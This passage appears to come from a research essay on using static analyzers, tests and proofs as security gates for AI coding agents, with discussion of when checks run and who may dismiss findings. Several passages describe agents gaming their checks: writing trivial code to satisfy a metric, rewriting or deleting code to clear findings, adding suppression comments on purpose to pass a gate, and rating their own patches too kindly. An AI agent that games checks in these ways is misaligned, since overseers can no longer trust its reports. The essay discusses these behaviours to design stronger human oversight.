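The loop nearly tripled the number of programs judged good using the analyzer, but slightly reduced the number judged good independently. Of the 40 programs originally flagged, 16 were already secure, so clearing their findings could add clean programs but not secure ones. Some changes removed the flagged pattern but left the program insecure (8.6% to 12.1% of cases with Steering), and others broke the program.

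Testing on 73 tasks with noisy security labels could easily miss a small improvement, so the lack of statistical significance doesn't rule one out. But the two Qwen models showed little sign of improvement. Their share of working, secure programs rose in only one of eight comparisons, by half a percentage point. The analyzer also contributed less to DeepSeek's gain than it seems. When DeepSeek criticized and revised its own code without the analyzer, 63.5% of its programs worked and were secure, compared with 64.4% for Steering.

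Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and tested 66 techniques on one model. The security techniques reduced the number of findings far more often than they increased the share of code that both worked and was secure. The review also found models gaming single automated measures of quality, in some cases by learning to write trivial code.

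### Averages that hide wrong verdicts

An analyzer can get the overall rate of insecure code right while misjudging many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, tested this on 1,080 Python samples. GPT-4o wrote ten samples for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and revising its own work. Each task carried the risk of one particular weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for that weakness, and a second reviewer, who checked a tenth of them, almost always agreed.

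| | Called secure | Individual verdicts correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 61% | | | |
| Semgrep | 60% | 65% | 52% | 54% |
| CodeQL | 80% | 61% | 67% | 34% |

Semgrep's total of vulnerable samples is almost exactly right because it wrongly flagged roughly 200 secure samples and missed roughly 200 vulnerable ones, so the errors canceled out. That total might be good enough for a researcher comparing two models, but a gate has to pass or block each change individually.

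The baseline for correct verdicts is 61%, the share a tool would get by calling every sample secure, and CodeQL only matched it. Semgrep's clean scans were somewhat informative, since about 30% of the samples it passed were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all samples. But 30% is still high for code that has passed a security check.

GPT-4o is an old model. The reviewers looked only for the weakness each task targeted, so a sample they called secure could have had other weaknesses, and some of the analyzers' apparent false positives may have been real problems. The vulnerable code that neither tool flagged included a redirect check, much like the shop's, that an attacker could bypass with encoded characters.

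### Where "7 to 21 times" comes from

The claim that analyzers overstate security by 7 to 21 times comes from Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* They tested three methods for making models write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder adapt the model itself, while PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until an analyzer finds nothing. The study compared the share of programs that CodeQL didn't flag with the share that passed tests of both function and security:

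| | Not flagged by CodeQL | Working and secure | Ratio | Did not run properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 11.4 | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 21.6 | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 7.4 | 60.0% |

The ratio counts a broken program with no dangerous pattern as an error by the analyzer, even though CodeQL doesn't check whether programs work. In PromSec, 60% of the programs didn't run properly, so at most 40% could have run and had a clean scan. Dividing 40 by 13.3 gives a ratio of at most about 3, instead of 7.4. The same calculation gives at most 6 for SVEN and 12 for SafeCoder. These figures still include programs that ran but failed the ordinary tests.

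There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, were old even at the time. The paper also reports that more programs passed a stricter measure, which required satisfying two analyzers and a language model as well as passing the tests, than passed the tests alone. That shouldn't be possible. The study also doesn't independently confirm the results from Lunghi and colleagues, because three researchers worked on both.

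The claim is therefore best read as a warning about measurement. A team that scores its agents only by clean scans will give credit for code that is broken or has undetected vulnerabilities. PromSec, the only one of the three that kept revising until an analyzer found no more problems, had the cleanest scans and the most broken programs. It also produced the most code that was both working and secure, so its clean scans had some value, but they were a very poor estimate of how much it had achieved.

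### What agents' changes contain

Most of these experiments had a model write a single file. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) tested full agents on 105 changes to real C and C++ projects. Each task started from the code just before a programmer's change introduced a memory-safety vulnerability, and the agent had to make the same change. The projects averaged 2,845 files, and the task descriptions didn't mention security.

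The best combination, the SWE-agent framework with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8%. About half of its correct solutions had a known or suspected security problem, so passing a project's ordinary tests is weak evidence of security. This doesn't mean that agents write less secure code than people, because every task was one that a programmer had already gotten wrong.

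Newer models still have this problem. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced a similar benchmark, SusVibes, and found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agents' working solutions. When Kadam ran SusVibes with current models in 2026, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. This second figure is a share of all tasks rather than of working solutions, so the two aren't directly comparable. If an agent produced working code for 80% of tasks, four in ten tasks would mean half of its working solutions were insecure.

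Benchmarks concentrate on tasks where security mistakes are likely. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) looked at everyday work instead, examining 4,022 pull requests from coding agents. It used a language model as the main judge, along with manual analysis, and found at least one "security smell", a sign of risky practice, in 38.9% of the pull requests. A smell isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and 82.3% of the smells concerned the integrity of the software supply chain, the outside code and tools that a project relies on.

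Passwords and keys left in the code made up nearly all the critical smells. People working alongside the agents introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked secrets. Automated checks and human reviewers together missed 81.1% of these secrets before the code was merged. A gate for agents' pull requests therefore needs to check everything in them, including the parts people wrote.

Merged changes also contain ordinary quality problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran SonarQube on Python projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes by agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced new findings. Of the 1,190 findings, 1,059 were code smells, such as repeated text and overly complicated functions. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity. Nearly half of the bugs were calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program when it reaches that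 line.

The study had no comparison group of human fixes, so it can't show that agents are worse than humans. Larger changes had more findings, and once Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for size, the differences between agents mostly disappeared. SonarQube reported no vulnerabilities in any of the 1,210 changes. That result is hard to interpret given the recall figures above, because the fixes may have been safe or the free edition of SonarQube may have missed their flaws.

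### Flaws with no pattern to match

Some of the most serious flaws consist of something the programmer left out. This code stores players' scores for an online game:

```python
@app.post("/scores")
@login_required
def save_score():
    scores.save(current_user(), request.json["score"])

@app.delete("/scores")
def clear_scores():
    scores.delete_all()
```

The line `@login_required` makes the server check that a visitor has logged in before it runs the function below. The first function has this line but stores whatever number the player's browser sends, so a player can claim any score without playing. The second function lacks the line, so anyone on the internet can erase every score.

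No line here contains a dangerous call. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating vulnerabilities in generated code, explains that analyzers are very good at flagging dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. A rule could demand `@login_required` on every function that handles requests, but it would then flag the login page, which has to be open to everyone. Taint tracking doesn't help with the false score either. It can follow the score from the visitor to the database, but storing the score is the function's purpose. The server should have calculated the score itself, and nothing in the code expresses that requirement.

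Agents make these mistakes often. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each built a browser game and a web application for families. Of the 30 pull requests, 26 contained at least one vulnerability. The security company DryRun ran the test and counted the vulnerabilities with its own product, so the total should be treated with some caution, but the examples are specific. All three games accepted scores or balances from the player's browser without checking them. The agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but didn't apply it to the live connections used in multiplayer mode. They also wrote code to limit repeated requests, which slows password guessing, but never connected it to the application.

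In the last two cases, a search for the protective code would find it, but the analyzer would also have to identify which routes into the program need the protection and confirm that it covers all of them. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found a related limit when they used CodeQL to look for 12 types of weakness. CodeQL's queries found no examples of six types and didn't cover three of those at all. They used a language model for the rest, including missing authentication.

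A team can make some omissions detectable by adding its own rule. If every function that handles requests must declare who may use it, even if that is "everyone", an analyzer can flag any function without a declaration. Lopopolo favors simple, factual checks like this. This one would have flagged the unprotected delete function, though the agent could then have cleared the warning by declaring the function open to everyone.

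### What a gate still removes

Defenders of scanning can still argue that a gate doesn't have to find every vulnerability to be worth running, and that it removes well-known ones with very little effort. The evidence supports both points. RiskyPy consists largely of well-known dangerous patterns, and the analyzers flagged most of its insecure programs. In Snyk's own benchmark, the company's analyzer also found more of the known vulnerabilities than Claude Code did.

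Acting on the findings can also take relatively few extra tokens. On RiskyPy, Steering raised DeepSeek's share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4% while using 1.7 times as many output tokens as writing without guidance. FDSP reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as many, and having the model criticize its own work took 18.3 times as many. Steering runs Semgrep after every line, which made DeepSeek take 9.6 times as long, though that meant only about 19 seconds per program.

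A gate is also useful for catching leaked secrets. Many keys have a recognizable format, so a scanner can find them without understanding the program, and reviewers evidently overlook them.

The reply holds as long as the team treats a clean scan as evidence only about the rules it checked. A scan for SQL injection can give a team good reason to think that a common form of that bug is absent, but it doesn't check whether a stranger can delete the scores. Reducing human review because the scans are clean would be a mistake, since the remaining vulnerabilities are the ones the scans don't detect.

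### Tests, attacks and proofs

A security test can catch a missing check because it examines what the program does. For the game, one test would send the delete request without logging in and check that the program refuses it. Another would submit an enormous score for a game nobody had played. Both tests are short and, unlike a general rule, can reflect what this program is supposed to allow.

Security tests only help if someone thinks to write them, and an agent that forgets a login check will probably also forget to test for it. *SecureVibe* (2026) examined agents' working steps and found that agents that wrote insecure code were less likely to plan for, implement or test security requirements that the task hadn't stated. Explicitly training a model to plan and test for security increased its share of working, secure solutions on four benchmarks, including for types of weakness absent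 from the training. A team that can't train a model could try the same idea by having someone list the security requirements, and a test for each, before the agent starts.

Attacking the running program gives stronger evidence, but only when the attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues had a working attack for each original vulnerability, but these attacks couldn't reveal new vulnerabilities that an agent introduced. They added Semgrep to look for those, then manually examined 120 of the programs it flagged. Only 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions, and 49.6% were fine.

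Attacks also have to be run alongside tests of whether the program works. On BaxBench, Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's programs that an attack could break from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that both worked and were secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%, because many servers had become unreachable.

Proofs can go further than either. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run part of a library on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. The proofs cover every input $x$ below a fixed size:

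$$\forall x,\; |x| < 64\text{ MB}: \quad \text{the program exits normally on } x$$

Here a normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed internal check. While working on the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, so they were impractical for most projects.

A machine-checked proof is well suited to gating an agent that optimizes against its checks. An agent can satisfy an analyzer by rewriting code into a form the rules don't recognize, but a proof checker verifies every step of the argument, so the agent can pass only by establishing the stated property. The remaining weakness is the choice of property. If the property is that the program never crashes, an agent could meet it by removing the feature, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The game would also meet it, even though its server lets a stranger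 delete every score, because the deletion causes no error.

The guarantees are also limited. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 starting points in the libraries and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, but not to other ways into the same library or to larger inputs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the proofs concern compiled code. That rules out errors introduced by the compiler, but a version compiled for a different processor would need its own proof.

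For memory errors in widely used libraries, this is far better evidence than a clean scan. To prove that a particular application enforces its own rules, a team would first have to write down precisely who may do what. A proof could then establish that only a logged-in administrator can clear the scores, but a person would still have to decide whether that rule was right.

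## When a check should run, what it should block and who may dismiss a finding

Few teams can prove their applications secure, so most will keep relying on checks that miss bugs and raise false alarms. They have to decide when each check runs, which findings block a change and who can dismiss them. Facebook's developers ignored Infer's findings when it reported them in a nightly list, but began fixing them when it reported them during code review. Two proposed explanations are that developers had to switch context less during review and that the findings went to the people they were relevant to. It isn't clear that either explanation applies to an AI agent.

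### Context and relevance for an agent

A direct test would give an agent the same findings twice, once in the session that wrote the code and once in a new session. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the answers here are inferences.

When an agent's session ends, the agent loses its working context, including the task, the files it has read and its test results. A later session starts with the repository and whatever its prompt contains, and has to rebuild the rest.

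An agent can quickly rebuild some of the context it needs to fix a finding. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* describes an agent that receives a finding, explores the relevant files and repairs the code, typically in 2 to 4 minutes. Delay slows people down much more. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), engineers can fix a defect in minutes if they learn of it while coding and in hours if they learn of it during review, but a fix can take days once the defect is in production. Judged only by time saved, early reporting probably matters less for an agent than for a person.

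The reasons behind the code are harder to recover. An agent may have set a server to listen on `0.0.0.0` because its prompt required it, but a later agent may see only the flagged setting. Models usually removed this setting even when they were given the requirement, so an agent without it is unlikely to do better. A team can preserve some of this context by storing the task description and test results with the pull request.

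Facebook's other explanation, relevance, seems to apply mainly to the person who asked the agent for the change. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes the difficulty of finding the right developer for an old bug, but a team can give any finding to any agent. Someone still has to judge whether a doubtful finding matters, and the best person is usually whoever asked for the change. That person is thinking about the change while it is open and may have forgotten it a month later.

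Early feedback also doesn't help if the agent is unable to fix the problem. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) studied how agents repairing bugs use the results of running code, a different kind of in-session feedback from static analysis. Claude Code changed its code after a run in 67.5% of cases and Codex in 31.0%. Most repairs took a single edit, and further rounds often failed to produce a correct fix. Sometimes the agent's own tests passed but the official ones failed. In other cases, the agent saw the error but couldn't solve the underlying problem.

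### What early findings cost

Lunghi and colleagues measured the cost of feedback in output tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. Each figure is a multiple of what the same model used without guidance:

| Method | When and how feedback arrives | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and Steering | During writing, after a flagged line | 0.9 to 1.9 times |
| FDSP | After a complete program, from the analyzer's report | 1.9 to 9.8 times |
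| Self-Refine | After a complete program, from the model's own criticism | 1.0 to 18.3 times |
| PromSec | After a complete program, without showing the model the report | 4.7 to 24.1 times |

Fixing a finding while the model is still writing takes little rework because the model rewrites only the code after the point the harness returns to. FDSP's resource use depends on how much the analyzer reports. It stayed between 1.9 and 2.3 times the baseline on SecEvalPlus, where findings are rare, and reached 4.9 to 9.8 times on the other two benchmarks.

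The methods differ in more than when they give feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. FDSP, for example, has the model propose several repairs and try each one. Self-Refine used almost no extra resources with the smallest model but at least 14 times as many with DeepSeek. A check on finished code can use few resources if it only returns a list of findings, as in Wynter's experiment.

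Early checks can also be slow even when they save tokens. With DeepSeek, running Semgrep after every line made Steering slower than the Semgrep version of FDSP on all three benchmarks. With the slower 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, writing with guidance took only 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as writing without it.

A deeper analyzer that takes five seconds per run would add more than eight minutes to writing a 100-line file if it ran after every line, but only five seconds if it ran once at the end. Some rules also report false problems in an unfinished program. For example, an imported library looks unused until the agent writes the line that uses it. The end of the session seems the best time for most checks, because the program is complete and the agent still has its context.

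### How long problems last after a merge

Early checks would matter less if someone reliably fixed the problems later. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as an agent's name or email address. They ran Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep on the code before and after each commit, counted the new findings on changed lines, and then checked whether those findings remained in the project's latest version.

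The commits introduced 484,366 findings, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. Liu and colleagues could track 464,900 of them, and 105,364 (22.7%) were still there:

| Time since the commit | Findings tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
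| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of problems still present is about the same after nine months as in the first three. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, the oldest group would have far fewer left. Perhaps they remove most problems soon after the commit and seldom return to the rest. That would be a good reason to catch problems before the merge, but the table can't confirm it because the four groups contain different commits.

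Some of the slow repairs concerned bugs that a simple check can find. In the project Firecrawl, the agent Devin added a call like this one, shortened here:

```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url):
    return await self.async_generate_llms_text(url, cache=cache)
```

One line of code uses `cache`, which is never defined, so the program fails when it reaches that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Undefined names like this one made up 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness findings, and a linter can report them without running the program. In another case, Copilot added a possible SQL injection vulnerability to a Microsoft data tool, where it stayed for several weeks.

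The AI-authored commits also cleaned up code, removing slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748). But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. These results are consistent with Lopopolo's use of background agents to keep code tidy, but they give no reason to expect the same agents to remove vulnerabilities.

The 22.7% survival rate is uncertain. If someone deletes or rewrites a file, its findings count as gone even though nobody set out to fix them. Liu and colleagues checked 99 findings by hand, and their accuracy figures imply that 48 of them had survived. They don't explain why this share is so much higher than the overall rate. A few huge commits may dominate the total, since commits with any findings had more than 17 on average. The share of commits that introduced a problem is also unclear. The paper gives 9.1% overall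 but at least 17.4% for each of the five assistants, which is impossible unless the two figures count commits differently.

Liu and colleagues had no human comparison, because many commits without an AI label may still contain AI-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared agents with people by following merged changes for 90 days, drawing on 33,596 pull requests from agents and 4,027 from people in the same projects. On several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from one another than from people. Lingering problems may therefore be common to software in general, and agents may add to them mainly by producing more code.

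People can also end up making late repairs. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) studied logging, the record of a program's activity that engineers use to diagnose failures, in 4,550 agent pull requests. Agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time, and people made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging.

### GitHub's checks on agents

GitHub introduced its checks on agents in four steps. In October 2025, its coding agent began checking the code it writes for vulnerabilities, risky dependencies and leaked secrets, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*. Copilot also reviews the code for quality, and the pull request's summary lists what the agent did about any problems.

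In March 2026, GitHub let repository administrators turn off individual validation tools for Copilot coding agent. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* gives the example of a project where CodeQL takes a long time. The agent also runs the project's own tests and linter.

In June 2026, GitHub extended the three security checks to other companies' agents. The checks are on by default and follow the repository's existing settings for GitHub's agent.

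Agentic autofix, added in July 2026, deals with existing findings. Someone assigns a finding to the agent, which explores the code, proposes a repair and reruns the original analysis. If the finding is still there, the agent tries again before opening a draft pull request for a person to review. The rerun shows whether the finding is gone, but not whether the feature still works, so this process needs a deletion check and tests as much as any other.

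None of these steps creates a blocking gate. GitHub says the agent "attempts to resolve" the problems, but doesn't say in the announcements that a failed attempt stops the agent from submitting its pull request.

There is little evidence of the checks' effect. In June 2026, GitHub reported that they had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October, but it didn't report how many changes the tools had scanned, how many findings were false or how many the agents left unresolved. Hundreds is a small number for a service included in every paid Copilot plan. Zoncolan helped find more than 1,100 significant security issues in one year at Facebook alone, although the two counts aren't equivalent.

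### What should stop a merge

To block a merge, a GitHub repository needs a separate rule. GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* lists three conditions under which such a rule stops a pull request:

- a required tool reports a finding at or above a chosen severity;
- a required tool hasn't finished its analysis;
- the repository hasn't set up a required tool.

The last two prevent a missing scan from passing as a clean one. They also let an administrator turn off a slow in-session check without removing the check at the merge.

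GitHub lets teams choose which security findings block a merge, from critical ones only to all of them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs requires CodeQL on every pull request to a project's main branch and blocks the merge until someone fixes any new finding rated high or critical. Anyone who dismisses a finding without fixing it has to give a valid reason.

GitHub's rule can miss security flaws because it applies only when all the lines that a finding identifies are part of the change. In Facebook's Pysa example, an engineer's change to speed up a page sent visitors' input to an old, unsafe database function. The dangerous query was not in the change, so a rule like GitHub's would probably let the change merge. Nightly scans are still needed to catch such cases.

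Severity alone is also the wrong measure, because it describes how bad a problem would be if the finding were true, not how likely the finding is to be true. Google and Facebook block on findings they are very sure about. A team that blocks on severity alone may stop changes over an unreliable rule, such as Semgrep's rule on command-line text, which did more harm than good despite its high severity. A team should remove unreliable rules from the blocking set before choosing which severity to block on.

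Being able to contest a finding matters more when an agent writes the code. A developer blocked by a false finding will complain or ask for an exception, but an agent with no way to contest it can get through only by changing correct code, which encourages overcompliance. Any check that blocks agents should offer a way to appeal. This is an inference, since no study has compared blocking gates with and without an appeal process.

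Lopopolo argues for few blocking gates at merge because other changes pile up while one waits. A check at the end of a session delays only one agent, and nobody else is waiting for its work yet. A team can therefore accept Lopopolo's argument about merges and still enforce strict checks within the session.

### How suppressions age

Developers usually make an exception to a check by suppressing its warning. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects that use Pylint, or about one for every six files. The number of suppressions in a project generally grows over time.

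In a closer study of ten of the projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer hid a warning. Often a developer had fixed the problem but left the comment, and in 99 cases Pylint had renamed the rule.

A useless suppression is harmless until the code around it changes. In Java, a comment can tell the analyzer SonarQube to report nothing on a line:

```java
statement.executeQuery(query); // NOSONAR
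```

Suppose a SQL query contains only the program's own constants, so it is correct to suppress the injection finding with a comment. A year later, an agent edits an earlier line and adds a visitor's name to the query. The program is now open to SQL injection, but the old comment still hides any finding on the line that runs the query.

Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression later hid new findings, at least 184 in total. One comment at the top of a file originally hid 3 findings and later hid 56 more, the nearest 264 lines below it. On average, the affected code was added 231 days after the suppression. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people wrote the suppression and the later code, so the later author may never have known about it.

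Banning suppressions would be a mistake, because developers usually have reasons for them. Hu and colleagues collected explanations for 446 suppressed findings. False positives accounted for 34.4% of the reasons, deliberate choices such as a team's naming style for 26.8%, and badly configured analyzers for 21.1%. Over half of these findings came from student projects, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

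### When an agent writes the suppression

CodeCureAgent, the system from Joos and colleagues, suppresses the findings it judges false. Before it edits anything, it must decide whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program. It then gives a verdict and a reason.

In one case, SonarQube flagged a private field in a Java class as unused and recommended deleting it. But the class relied on Lombok, a library that generates code using the field when the program compiles, so deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube stopped reporting this case.

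The agent can suppress a finding with a comment on one line or with an annotation that covers a whole method or class. Joos and colleagues told it to prefer the comment, because an annotation on a class could hide future findings anywhere in that class. But the comment hides every rule's findings on that line. Where an analyzer allows it, as Pylint does, a suppression should name one rule and cover one line.

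The agent made most of its mistakes when dismissing findings. Joos and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the agent was wrong about 19 of the 100 findings it dismissed and 5 of the 191 it accepted.

Joos and colleagues point out that a wrong suppression at least doesn't change what the program does. That is a fair defense for code smells, which made up most of their findings, but a poor one for a vulnerability, because the program stays open to attack and later scans no longer report the problem.

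### Who may dismiss a finding

A code author that can approve its own exceptions can always pass the gate, because one suppression comment clears any finding. Adding the comment also takes less work than fixing the code and breaks no tests. A well-behaved agent will dismiss some findings by mistake, as CodeCureAgent did, and an agent inclined to cheat can easily dismiss them on purpose.

Models may also judge their own work too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models rate code patches from 1 to 10. It reports that they went easier on a patch presented as something they had written earlier in the conversation than on the same kind of patch presented as a neutral proposal.

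This doesn't seem to require a model to recognize its own style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), one model, Claude Haiku, clearly preferred its own solutions, but the preference disappeared once surface cues to authorship were removed. Together, the two results suggest moving the judgment to a fresh session that contains the code and the finding but not the author's conversation. Losing that context makes a later repair harder, but it could make a later review fairer. Neither study tested suppressions, so this too is inference.

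*ProdPilot* (2026), a system that prepares AI-written projects for release, uses each rule's checker to decide whether a repair worked and never accepts the agent's own report of success. It sends anything it can't resolve to a person, along with the location and the reason. This works when the rule is right, but if the rule is wrong, someone has to overrule the checker. A second model may be too ready to accept a reassuring explanation, so a person should make that decision for security findings.

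GitHub already has a suitable mechanism, built for human developers. Under the setting described in GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal*, people who can edit a repository can only request a dismissal, which an organization owner or security manager then approves or denies. A denied finding stays open. GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* (2025) announced the setting in March and advised teams to weigh the added control against development speed. GitHub's *You can now require reviews before closing Dependabot alerts* (2025) announced in December that the setting also covers alerts about vulnerable dependencies.

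The setting controls dismissals in GitHub's list of findings. But a suppression comment is an ordinary edit to a file, so an agent could use one to avoid the approval process wherever the analyzer supports such comments. A gate can prevent this by reporting every new suppression, and every change to the analyzer's settings, as a finding. Wynter's deletion check handles removed files the same way.

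Human approval limits how many exceptions a team can handle. Suppose each change produces one finding and agents contest 30% of them, about the rate at which CodeCureAgent judged findings false. Lopopolo's team, with 1,500 pull requests in five months, would get about three exception requests a day. Lin's browser project, at its peak of 1,000 commits an hour, would get 300 an hour, far more than anyone could read.

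A team with many agents therefore has to reserve human review for the exceptions that matter. Only 39 of the 7,357 suppressions that Hu and colleagues counted in Python projects concerned security. Pylint isn't mainly a security tool, so a security analyzer would lead to more security suppressions, but most exceptions will probably still be about style. An agent could approve style exceptions itself if it records a reason and a person reads a sample.

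Suppressions should also expire. Hu and colleagues suggest showing developers their suppressed findings again after a certain time. A nightly job could do part of this by removing each suppression comment from a copy of the code and running the analyzer. If no finding appears, an agent can delete the comment. If one does, and the surrounding code has changed since the suppression was approved, a person should review it again.

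### A design for each stage

The table applies these points to the five stages at which a check can run. "Evidence" means a deployment or experiment supports the entry, and "inference" means the entry only follows from such results. The evidence for the last three stages comes mostly from human programmers, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement with agents.

| Stage | Findings that belong there | Do they block? | Who may dismiss them | What to measure |
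|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the agent writes | Quick rules with a local fix that don't conflict with the task (evidence) | No, they only interrupt the agent (inference) | The agent, with a recorded reason (inference) | Working programs broken, and time added (evidence) |
| End of the session | Vulnerabilities, secrets, risky dependencies, broken project rules and removed features (evidence) | Yes, until the agent repairs or contests each one (inference) | The agent for style, but a person for security (inference) | Repairs that compile and keep the feature (evidence) |
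| Review | Contested findings, new suppressions and anything that needs judgment (inference) | No, but a reviewer can withhold approval (evidence) | A reviewer who didn't write the change (inference) | Share of findings that people act on (evidence) |
| Merge | Serious findings from rules that are rarely wrong (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | A security manager or the code's owner, never the agent (inference) | False blocks, waiting time and overrides (inference) |
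| Nightly scan | Problems in old code, results of new rules and expired suppressions (evidence for the first two, inference for the last) | No (evidence) | Security engineers for vulnerabilities, the code's owner for the rest (inference) | How long findings survive, and known bugs that the scan missed (evidence) |
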